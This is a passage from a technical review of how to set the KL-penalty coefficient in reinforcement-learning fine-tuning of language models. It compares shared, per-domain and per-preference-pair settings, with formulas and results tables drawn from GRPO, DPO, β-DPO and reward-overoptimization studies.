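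A shared KL budget can also be convenient to set. *SPO* (2024), which presents a planning-based reinforcement-learning algorithm, reports that a limit on the divergence was far easier to choose than a penalty coefficient because it depended less on the scale of the rewards, and that one limit worked in every environment tried. That limit applied to each policy update, so the result is only indirect evidence about an anchor. It also supports using the same divergence limit across environments, which generally implies a different penalty coefficient in each.

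A single coefficient removes the need to decide which domain each prompt belongs to, which is difficult for open-ended prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5,000 chat prompts into twelve subjects. The largest, technology and computing, made up 24.0%, and mathematics and statistics made up 4.4%. One prompt is a request for a worked numerical example of a matrix technique, so it could take either a chat or a mathematics coefficient. This argument is weaker when every prompt comes with its own checker, because the training program must already know the domain to compute the reward.

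Finally, designers can deal with some differences between tasks by rescaling the rewards without changing β. In two of their mixed runs, Yin and colleagues scored mathematics or general-knowledge questions with a verifier and chat prompts with a reward model, and divided the reward-model scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. The efficiency argument makes sense only with some such conversion, because it adds up rewards from different tasks. But in a run with an anchor, dividing the chat rewards by 20 has the same effect on the optimal chat policy as multiplying β for chat by 20, so the designer has still set the anchor's strength by domain.

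GRPO's division by each prompt's standard deviation is a poor substitute for such a conversion if the aim is to maximize average success. Suppose a designer divides the rewards on the 50% and 1% prompts by their standard deviations under the reference model, then picks one β that uses the same 0.405 nats in total. The 1% prompt accounts for 0.360 of those nats, and the summed success is 0.826, well below the equal split's 0.930. A designer might accept this to make progress on hard problems, but the theorem does not support it as a way to raise average success, even though it uses only one β.

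### Recipes that share settings across domains

Several groups have trained one model on many domains without adjusting the algorithm for each one. The KL coefficients they have published are usually zero.

Pardinas and colleagues trained on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling (producing valid calls to outside software), all with automatic checks. Their objective has no KL term, so the anchor had zero strength in every domain. They list the learning rate, the clipping range and the mixture of domains among the settings to tune, but not an anchor. Mean reward rose in all five domains. On benchmarks outside the training data, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, from 61.4% to 70.8% on programming problems, and by about one point on each of two tests of science and general knowledge. Training on mathematics and code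 alone gave 67.2% on the programming problems, so adding the other three domains did not appear to reduce accuracy there. They note that rising rewards do not rule out harm from mixing, because they trained no single-domain models for comparison.

The same recipe doesn't support keeping every setting constant, because it did better with a length penalty that varied by problem. Training penalized responses that came close to the length limit. In the final version, the penalty on a correct answer was proportional to the success rate on that problem, so that the policy could write more on hard problems. With a constant penalty and everything else the same, accuracy was 71.7% on AIME 2025 instead of 78.3%, and 67.7% on the programming problems instead of 70.8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks. Because a length penalty is not an anchor, this comparison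 doesn't show whether varying β would bring a similar gain.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in four domains, using the same GRPO configuration with the KL penalty switched off. Mathematics and question answering had pass/fail rewards, code was scored by the share of tests passed, and another language model judged the creative writing against a reference response.

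| Domain | Before training | Trained on this domain alone | Trained on all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Joint training with shared settings achieved about 90% of the specialist's gain in mathematics, 80% in code and 55% in question answering, and slightly more than the specialist's gain in writing. These are single runs, so gaps of about a point may be noise. The four-point shortfall in code is less likely to be noise, but the data mixture, the choice of checkpoint or the shared settings could have caused it.

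Yin and colleagues went further in mixing kinds of reward. They trained another four-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and no KL penalty, using 5,000 prompts per run and the same optimizer settings throughout. Some of their results were:

| Training prompts and reward | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
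| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Half of each, each with its own reward | 81.0 | 46.5 |

The mixed runs kept the gains in mathematics but fell short of the chat-only run on open-ended conversation, probably in part because they had half as many chat prompts. When Yin and colleagues trained on 3,000 chat prompts alone, for half as many updates, the chat score was 46.4. On a second chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, the two mixed runs scored 76.6 and 76.3, against 79.4 for chat alone. So the unanchored policy could learn from both rewards at once, at least for the 60 updates in each run. A longer run would have given it more chance to exploit the reward model.

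*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared training one model jointly on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use with training a specialist in each domain and combining them afterward. Apart from its length, the joint run used nearly the same settings as the specialists' runs. The joint model averaged 61.2 across nine benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for the combined specialists, and took 58.3% of the GPU-hours. The training details don't include a KL coefficient, however, so the result supports shared settings in general but not any particular anchor strength.

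*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also omits the KL term from its multi-domain training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) is an exception. It keeps a KL penalty during prolonged training on diverse reasoning tasks, although it replaces the reference model from time to time. It credits the penalty with stabilizing training, preserving output variety and limiting overfitting to spurious rewards.

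These recipes show that developers can train one model on quite different tasks without a separate coefficient for each. They are weaker evidence for a shared anchor, because a β of zero removes the penalty for distance from the reference model on every task and leaves no KL budget to divide among them. The results therefore support dropping the anchor at least as well as sharing it. None of these recipes includes the most direct test, which would compare one positive β with coefficients tuned by domain at the same average divergence.

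### The two premises

The efficiency argument depends on equal trust in the reward and an equal cost of drift, and it is easy to work out what happens when either fails. Suppose that an extra unit of proxy reward in domain $i$ is worth $a_i$ units of true reward, and that a nat of drift there costs $c_i$ times the standard amount. Repeating the trade between prompts with these weights gives the best coefficient for the domain:

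$$\beta_i=\beta\,\frac{c_i}{a_i}.$$

If a unit of reward is worth half as much in creative writing as in mathematics, writing needs twice the β. If each nat of drift also does three times as much damage in writing, writing needs six times the β. A single coefficient is best only when $c_i/a_i$, the ratio of damage per nat to value per unit of reward, is the same in every domain.

Those who would set β by domain or by preference pair mostly reject the premise of equal trust, since a reward model may be less reliable than an answer checker and some preference labels are less reliable than others. The premise of equal harm fails if drift on one task damages the model's other abilities more than drift on another does. Those who would drop the anchor deny that distance from the reference model is harmful in itself. If they are right, every $c_i$ is zero, and so is every β.

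## The case for setting the strength by domain

Several groups already use different anchor strengths for different tasks, but few have tested whether this helps. The main argument for doing so is that some rewards are more reliable than others. If a reward model that scores poems is less reliable than an answer checker, the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference model should be larger on poetry than on tasks with checkable answers.

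### Different settings for different tasks

Ziegler and colleagues set the anchor separately for each of their four tasks. The style continuations had only 24 tokens, so the KL targets of 6 and 10 nats allowed 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. In summarization, the coefficient for news was more than three times the one for Reddit posts. The overall scale of the rewards can't explain this difference, because each reward model had mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses. The news reference model also used a lower sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely and means that unusual ones add more to the KL. The difference in anchor strength between news and Reddit was therefore probably even larger than the difference in coefficients.

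The harm from drift also differed between these tasks. The style tasks relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, whereas labelers of summaries had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, so the reward discouraged some of the damage that drift might cause. The four settings reflect the researchers' judgment about each task, but the human evaluations didn't test that judgment because they varied the amount of preference data and not the strength of the anchor.

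*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is closer to the question because a single policy learned all the tasks. DeepSeek trained it in one reinforcement-learning stage on reasoning, agent tasks (multi-step work with tools) and general prompts. Reasoning and agent tasks had rule-based rewards, while a model graded the general responses against a separate rubric for each prompt. The paper reports that different domains do best with different penalties, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. It gives no coefficients and no ablation (a comparison that changes only this setting), so the size of the benefit is unknown. DeepSeek's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the rule-based and rubric rewards differ in scale, they would therefore need different coefficients even if they were equally reliable.

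Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared anchor strengths for mathematics in *PrAg-PO*. They trained models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,523 competition problems, using a β of 0.001 in their standard GRPO runs. Raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse that ends many long runs, but accuracy was substantially lower. DAPO, which has no penalty, scored higher than GRPO at 0.001 on all three models, with 49.6% against 48.4%, 57.6% against 56.5%, and 60.7% against 54.1%, averaged over test questions. DAPO also uses a different clipping rule, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favors weak anchors because a later collapse doesn't lower the score.

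Translation seems to differ from mathematics. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), which covers texts from several subject areas, a β of 0.001 or 0.005 gave the best quality, and 0.02 and 0.05 did slightly worse. Removing the penalty made the outputs much shorter and less informative. Both domains did worse at the strongest settings, so they differ mainly in whether a β of zero is better than a very small one. None of these comparisons holds KL divergence equal, so they don't show that translation needs more restraint than mathematics.

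### Discounting an unreliable reward

The argument from trust can be made exact in a simple case. Suppose the proxy reward of a response is its true reward plus an error, $r=g+z$. Over the reference model's responses, $g$ and $z$ are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else about a response predicts its true reward. Let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true reward:

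$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

A response that scores one unit above average on the proxy is then only ρ units above average in true reward, because part of a high score usually comes from error in the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this and describes optimization effort as divided between increasing true reward and selecting for errors, in proportion to their variances.

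A policy that selects responses by their proxy scores therefore gains ρ units of true reward for each unit of proxy reward. If the designers would give up β units of true reward to avoid a nat of drift, training on the proxy should maximize

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;=\;\rho\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The right coefficient on the raw proxy is β/ρ. This is the earlier formula $\beta_i=\beta c_i/a_i$ with equal harm from drift and $a_i=\rho$.

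The results for normally distributed rewards show how much is lost by ignoring ρ. When the proxy reward has variance $s^2$ and the coefficient is $b$, the proxy gain is $s^2/b$ and the distance from the reference model is $s^2/(2b^2)$. If each nat of distance counts as a loss of β, the net gain in true reward is $\rho s^2/b-\beta s^2/(2b^2)$. The best coefficient, $b=\beta/\rho$, gives a net gain of $\rho^2s^2/(2\beta)$. Leaving the coefficient at β gives only $(2\rho-1)/\rho^2$ times that amount.

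| ρ | Right coefficient if β = 0.1 | Distance moved, relative to leaving it at 0.1 | Share of the net gain kept by leaving it at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.105 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 64% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 25% | 0% |

The correction hardly matters for a good checker or reward model. When half the reward's variance is error, leaving the coefficient unchanged loses the entire net gain, and when more than half is error, the policy ends up worse than the reference model by the designers' own accounting. The corrections are modest, though. A reward that is half error needs only twice the coefficient, while GRPO's normalization changes the effective coefficient by a factor of five between problems with success rates of 50% and 1%. Unless designers first control for such side effects, differences in reliability will be hard to detect in the coefficients that work best.

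### Correcting the reward instead

A defender of a single β can reply that the designers should multiply the reward by ρ instead of raising the coefficient. The two corrections are equivalent on a single domain, but when several domains share a network, scaling the reward works better. Multiplying the poetry reward by ρ reduces its influence on the shared weights relative to other domains, as it should if a unit of that reward is worth less. Raising the poetry coefficient leaves the reward at full strength and strengthens the penalty, which gives poetry 1/ρ times the weight it should have in the total.

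GRPO removes this advantage because its normalization cancels any factor applied to the rewards beforehand. A designer who keeps the normalization has to apply the discount afterward or put it in the coefficient.

Wang and colleagues call KL control a "last-resort hedge" and would rather improve the reward, because a policy kept closer to the reference model is still maximizing a flawed proxy. A coefficient set by domain has the same weakness. It treats every response in the domain alike, so if the reward model overrates long poems, a larger β for poetry restrains good poems as well as overrated ones.

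Correcting each response separately avoids this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over the response's reward. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², their cautious score is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

and the coefficient stays at β for every domain. Take a β of 0.1, one response with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.4, and another with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. Their cautious scores are 0.2 and 0.75, so the second response now beats the first. No choice of β could do this with the original scores, because the optimal policy always raises the probability of a higher-scoring response by a larger factor.

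The formula comes from choosing to be cautious and imagining an adversary who picks the worst reward distribution but incurs a KL penalty for departing from the estimated one. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation, with no adversary, gives $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which increases with uncertainty. They also note that the coefficient on the adversary's penalty need not equal the anchor's, but they set the two equal for simplicity. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule in training.

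*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) makes a similar correction without tying it to β. Its reward model outputs a distribution for each response, and the training program estimates uncertainty by comparing that distribution with those of recent responses. A separate coefficient sets how much the uncertainty lowers the reward. The policy can still move far from the reference model, as long as it moves toward responses that the reward model can score with low uncertainty.

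These methods depend on good estimates of uncertainty for individual responses, which are hard to obtain. A common approach trains several reward models and uses their disagreement. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance for a response has a typical error of about 71%. Averaging over 1,000 responses from a domain would cut this to about 2% if the errors were independent. The best argument for correcting by domain is that a designer can estimate a domain's average reliability fairly well from a sample far too small to correct each response. For instance, if the variance of scores across responses is 1.0 and the variance between models is 0.2, ρ is about 0.8 and the coefficient should rise by a quarter.

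However, disagreement between models doesn't reveal the mistakes they share, and models trained on the same preferences can share mistakes. If every model overrates long answers, they agree with one another, and the estimate of ρ comes out too high. Comparing scores with fresh human judgments would catch some of these shared errors. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labelers on the best of four texts 46% of the time for Reddit summaries and 38% for sentiment, where guessing would give 25%. Such figures at least show which domain's labels deserve less trust.

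### When errors grow with distance

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the most familiar form of reward exploitation. In that model, true reward keeps rising with proxy reward, only more slowly. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, true reward rose and then fell. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, had it label comparisons, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then learned from each proxy, with no KL penalty in most runs. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true reward followed

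$$\text{gain}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each proxy. The formula probably fails very close to the reference model, where it implies an infinite slope.

The gain peaks where its derivative, $a-b\ln d-b$, is zero, which is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The best KL budget is $d^2=e^{2(a/b-1)}$ nats, or about 55 if $a/b$ is 3 and about 20 if $a/b$ is 2.5. The gain falls back to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the best budget. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across proxy sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With $a$ constant, a drop of one sixth in $b$ raises $a/b$ from 2.5 to 3 and nearly triples the best budget.

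The best budget is thus sensitive to the quality of the reward model, which seems to favor separate budgets. But the curve is flat near its peak, so missing the best budget by a moderate factor costs little. Suppose three domains share a budget of 33 nats:

| a/b in the domain | Best budget (nats) | Gain at 33 nats, as a share of the domain's best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 97% |
| 2.5 | 20 | 96% |
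| 1.5 | 2.7 | −87% |

Separate budgets would add only 3 or 4 percentage points in the two domains with better reward models. But in the domain with the worst reward model, the shared budget leaves the policy well below the reference model. By this calculation, designers need to find the domains where the reward fails early and restrain the policy there, without having to tune every domain finely.

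Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data, but not the domain, and their prompts were a broad mixture of instructions. More data gave higher true reward and less exploitation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same divergence. This suggests that a divergence budget depends mainly on the reward model and could carry over to a larger policy, but applying the curve to separate domains is still an extrapolation.

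In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) reach a related conclusion without assuming a particular curve. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the gap between average proxy reward and average true reward after training is at most $C\,e$, where $e$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution. The factor $C$ measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution, and it grows quickly when the policy makes rare responses common.

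A policy K nats from that distribution has a $C$ of at least $e^{K/2}$. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and the designers can tolerate a gap of 0.2, the guarantee can hold for at most 2 ln 4, or 2.8, nats. Halving the error raises the limit to 4.2 nats. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound, so these figures are limits on the theorem's guarantee, not recommended budgets.

Tang and colleagues also split $C$ into a part for the prompts and a part for the policy, which matters when domains have unequal shares of the preference data. The prompt part is 10 for a domain that supplies 1% of the preference prompts and 2 for one that supplies a quarter of them, so the bound is five times looser in the rare domain even before the policy moves. To offset that, the policy would have to move at least 3.2 nats less.

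### How much movement preference data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and p describes how relevant those comparisons are to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons would then raise the budget by only 2.3 nats.

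Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference model knows nothing about the rewards, and the trained policy knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses. They prove that its gain in true reward is at most

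$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The KL budget alone limits it to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is also the relation between gain and distance for normally distributed rewards. The second bound comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the highest of roughly 2pM random draws. The expected value of that maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

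Once K exceeds log(1+2pM), a larger budget can't raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is nearly attainable by using all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. Picking the best suitable response from that ranking achieves the same growth, within a factor of about √2 when both the budget and the data are large. The growth is the same if labelers make random mistakes, but the guaranteed gain then also depends on how noisy their choices are.

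The domain affects the budget through p, the share of compared responses that bear on a typical prompt. Suppose a reward model has 100,000 comparisons. If a tenth of the compared responses bear on a typical coding prompt, the data support a budget of about 9.9 nats there. If only one in a thousand bears on a typical legal prompt, they support about 5.3. The shares differ by a factor of 100, but the budgets differ by a factor of less than two. So the theory supports separate budgets of the same order of magnitude, unless a domain has hardly any relevant data.

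The theorem also partly supports the defenders of calibration. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the average true reward of a response given the comparisons. Expected proxy reward then equals expected true reward, so too large a budget does no harm. Moving beyond log(pM) becomes dangerous only when the reward model is more confident than its data justify, as trained reward models often are.

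To test the growth law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, selected the response the proxy scored highest from samples of increasing size, and recorded the highest average true reward. They also reweighted the responses by exp(reward/β), as in the optimal policy for a KL penalty.

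A straight-line fit of that peak against √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results are good evidence that adding preference data raises the peak very slowly. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root explained 99.0% and did slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) did significantly better.

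The fits relate the peak gain to M, but they don't show that the best K equals log(pM). The experiments never varied p, the quantity that would differ by domain, and they involved no policy training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of several samples, partly because training also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward. A designer therefore can't copy a theoretical budget of 7 nats into a reinforcement-learning run. The theory is more useful for comparing domains. It predicts that a domain with a tenth as much relevant preference data as another should have a slightly smaller budget.

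### Checkers that make mistakes

Domains with automatic checkers differ in reliability too. A short mathematical answer is easy to compare with the correct one, while a few tests can miss errors in a long program. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker by the share of correct responses it passes (the true-positive rate) and the share of incorrect responses it passes (the false-positive rate). In the paper's theory, the direction of GRPO training depends on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If J is positive, accuracy rises. If J is zero, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

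They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with 10,239 Python problems and no KL penalty, repeating each setting with five random seeds. They checked each program properly and then flipped the result at random with chosen error rates. After 1,410 updates, the accuracy on 594 new problems was:

| Correct programs failed | Incorrect programs passed | J | Accuracy | Change from the starting model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
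| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

In theory, the noisy runs with positive J would eventually catch up with the clean one, because their noise slows training without changing its end point. The accuracies were still rising when the runs ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would. An anchor does change the end point. Rad and colleagues show that, for any positive β, the policy settles at an accuracy above the reference model's when J is positive and below it when J is negative. A stronger anchor brings either result closer to the reference model, so it can limit the damage from a misleading checker but can't raise accuracy above the reference model's in that case.

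With errors like those in this experiment, a less accurate checker needs a weaker anchor under the ordinary objective. The checker's mistakes are random on each check, so the policy can't learn which wrong programs will pass. An incorrect response earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a correct one earns J more, whereas with a perfect checker the difference would be 1. To reach the same policy as with a perfect checker, the designer must therefore multiply β by J, which weakens the anchor.

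Real tests usually err consistently, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Suppose 10% of the reference model's programs are correct, and another 5% are wrong but always pass. Training raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so a third of the additional passes are wrong. Each additional unit of proxy reward therefore adds two-thirds of a unit of true reward, and the right coefficient is 1.5β. If the tests instead passed wrong programs at random at the same overall rate, J would be 0.94 and the right coefficient 0.94β. A designer therefore needs to know both how often a checker errs and whether its errors recur on the same responses.

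GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which probably explains why wrongly passing programs did more harm than wrongly failing them at the same J. The average difference in normalized reward between correct and incorrect responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. On a problem with a 10% success rate, this difference is 3.3 with a perfect checker, 1.8 if the checker fails 70% of correct programs, and 0.7 if it passes 70% of incorrect ones. The starting model solved about 13% of the problems, so most of them had low success rates. On problems with a 90% success rate, failing correct programs would give a smaller difference than passing incorrect ones.

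With a fixed β, a smaller difference in normalized reward makes the anchor stronger relative to the useful part of the reward. GRPO therefore already tightens the anchor in domains with noisy checkers, whether or not the kind of noise warrants it. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early in training. A designer can do this by having people grade a sample of passed and failed responses in each domain. If J is zero or negative, the designer should repair the checker or leave the domain out, since no finite coefficient would make the training worthwhile.

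## The case for setting the strength for each preference pair

Setting the coefficient by domain gives every example in the domain the same value, although two preference labels on writing prompts can differ greatly in reliability. DPO computes its loss separately for each pair of responses, so a developer can give each pair its own β without extra sampling. Several groups have done this since 2024, and most report better scores than with a single β. But they disagree about which pairs should get the larger value, and a carefully tuned constant does about as well in the closest comparisons.

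### What β does to a single pair

In the DPO loss, β multiplies the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred response $y_w$, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected response $y_l$. This difference is the margin, $m$. The loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its gradient is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla m.$$

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at zero. As training widens a pair's margin m, its weight σ(−βm) falls toward zero and the pair has less and less effect on the policy. A larger β makes this happen at a smaller margin. At a margin of 5 nats, the weight is 0.38 for β = 0.1 and 0.08 for β = 0.5.

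| Margin (nats) | Weight σ(−βm), β = 0.1 | Weight σ(−βm), β = 0.5 | Gradient factor βσ(−βm), β = 0.1 | Gradient factor βσ(−βm), β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.062 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

The last two columns include the β in front of the weight. When all pairs share one β, that factor matters little, because common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel the gradient's overall scale. When β varies, it sets how much each pair counts relative to the others. A pair with a larger β therefore has a larger gradient at first, but that gradient fades sooner as the margin grows. Raising β strengthens a pair's gradient while βm is below about 1.28 and weakens it after that. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, prove that fixed weights on the losses cannot reproduce this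 effect, and the table shows why. A β of 0.5 gives five times the gradient of a β of 0.1 at a margin of zero, the same gradient at 5 nats, and about a five-hundredth of it at 20.

A single β allows for some differences between pairs if many people label each one, because the margin that minimizes the loss grows with their agreement. At β = 0.1, this margin is 22 nats if 90% choose $y_w$ and only 4 nats if 60% do. But preference datasets often record a single choice per pair. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin widens, whether people would nearly all prefer $y_w$ or be evenly split. A pair-specific β could supply the missing information about agreement.

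Setting β for each preference pair can weaken the theoretical basis of DPO. In DPO's derivation, the normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses to a prompt share one β. It still cancels if each prompt has its own β. But if a prompt has several pairs with different values, no single reward function and KL penalty lead to the resulting loss, and β is no longer strictly the reward deducted per nat of KL divergence. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies β from token to token, with a smaller value letting the policy deviate more at that position. It acknowledges that the normalizing terms then generally do not cancel.

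### Why pairs might need different values

In a preference dataset, some labels are wrong, and on some prompts people disagree about which response is better. Some rejected responses are nearly as good as the preferred ones, while others are gibberish. According to He and colleagues, UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model responses rated by GPT-4, is a mixture of this kind, with factual errors and safety failures as well as differences of style.

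*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that β should respond to such differences. The researchers used Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They treated its pairs as "low gap", since both responses are usually reasonable. For a "high gap" version, they kept the preferred responses and replaced the rejected ones with the output of a small fine-tuned model. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model separately on each version and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap pairs, but a larger β helped on high-gap pairs.

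This experiment varies β between whole datasets, so it supports setting β for each dataset at least as well as setting it for each pair. Wu and colleagues go further and set it for each pair because real data mix both kinds of pair.

### β-DPO: a value for each batch

β-DPO uses the policy's own margin to measure the gap. For each pair $i$ in a batch of 64, it computes $M_i=\beta_0 m_i$, with β₀ usually 0.1. It also keeps running estimates of the mean, $M_0$, and standard deviation of these values.

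The program then filters the batch by drawing 80% of the pairs at random, with probabilities that follow a bell curve around $M_0$. On any one draw, a pair two standard deviations from the mean is about one-seventh as likely to be chosen as a pair at the mean. Wu and colleagues want to drop both tails because a very large positive value suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one suggests that the pair is mislabeled.

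The remaining pairs then share one coefficient,

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big],$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch average and α sets the sensitivity. If α is 0.6, the running mean is 1.0 and the batch averages 1.5, β rises from 0.1 to 0.13. Applied to single pairs, the same rule is hazardous. A pair with $M_i=-1$ would get a β of −0.02, and a negative β rewards the policy for preferring the rejected response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes the rule for this, and also for discarding useful data and imposing one compromise value on pairs with very different margins.

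Because of this compromise, β-DPO adapts very little to the quality of any particular pair. If the program shuffles the data, the average of 51 pairs varies only about a seventh as much as the individual values do, and most of that variation depends on which pairs land in the same batch.

It still scored better than its baselines on HH. The figures are GPT-4 win rates against the dataset's preferred responses:

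| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Varying β only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only, β = 0.1 | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both | 30.2 | 57.1 |

Most of the gain comes from filtering in the small model and from varying β in the large one. But these differences may not be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced the running mean $M_0$ with six different constants, the larger model's win rate varied between 53.2% and 56.8% with no clear trend, so a difference of two or three points could be noise.

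Wu and colleagues also applied the rule to each pair separately, but it did worse than DPO. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch rule 34.9% and the pair rule 16.8%. They attribute the pair rule's result to outliers, which push individual values of β to extremes. DPO's low score is probably partly due to tuning, since their earlier result suggests that a mixture with so many high-gap pairs needs a constant β above the default of 0.1.

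### ε-DPO: a small test on each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) objects that β-DPO sets β by batch, although it was proposed on the grounds that β should match each pair. The paper adds that β-DPO's result depends on how the training program splits a batch across processors. Its alternative, ε-DPO, tests for each pair whether a slightly weaker or slightly stronger anchor would separate the two responses better.

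Training a second model at each β would take too much compute, so the program estimates what such models would do. The optimal policy at one β is a reweighted mixture of the optimal policy at another β and the reference model, so the program combines the logits (scores for each possible next token) of the policy and the reference model at each token. For a weaker anchor, β/(1+ε), it takes (1+ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference model's. For a stronger anchor, β/(1−ε), it takes (1−ε) times the policy's logits plus ε times the reference model's. DPO already runs both models on the pair, so the test needs no extra passes.

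The program then compares $\log\big(\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)\big)$ under the three policies. If this log-ratio rises steadily as the anchor weakens, the pair gets the smaller β for this step. If it rises steadily as the anchor strengthens, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise the pair keeps the current β. After the update, the batch's average β becomes the starting β for the next step.

A short calculation shows what decides the direction. If the estimate mixed the probabilities of whole responses, the log ratio would change in proportion to $m$, and the test would only check whether the margin is positive. Mixing token by token adds a correction. For small ε, the test lowers β when

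$$m>K(y_w)-K(y_l),$$

where $K(y)$ adds up, over the tokens of $y$, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Longer responses accumulate more divergence, so a long preferred response tilts the test toward a larger β. One of the examples that Lee and colleagues print fits this pattern. The preferred reply to a person who is losing teeth is much longer than the rejected one, and the test raises β even though the policy already favors that reply strongly.

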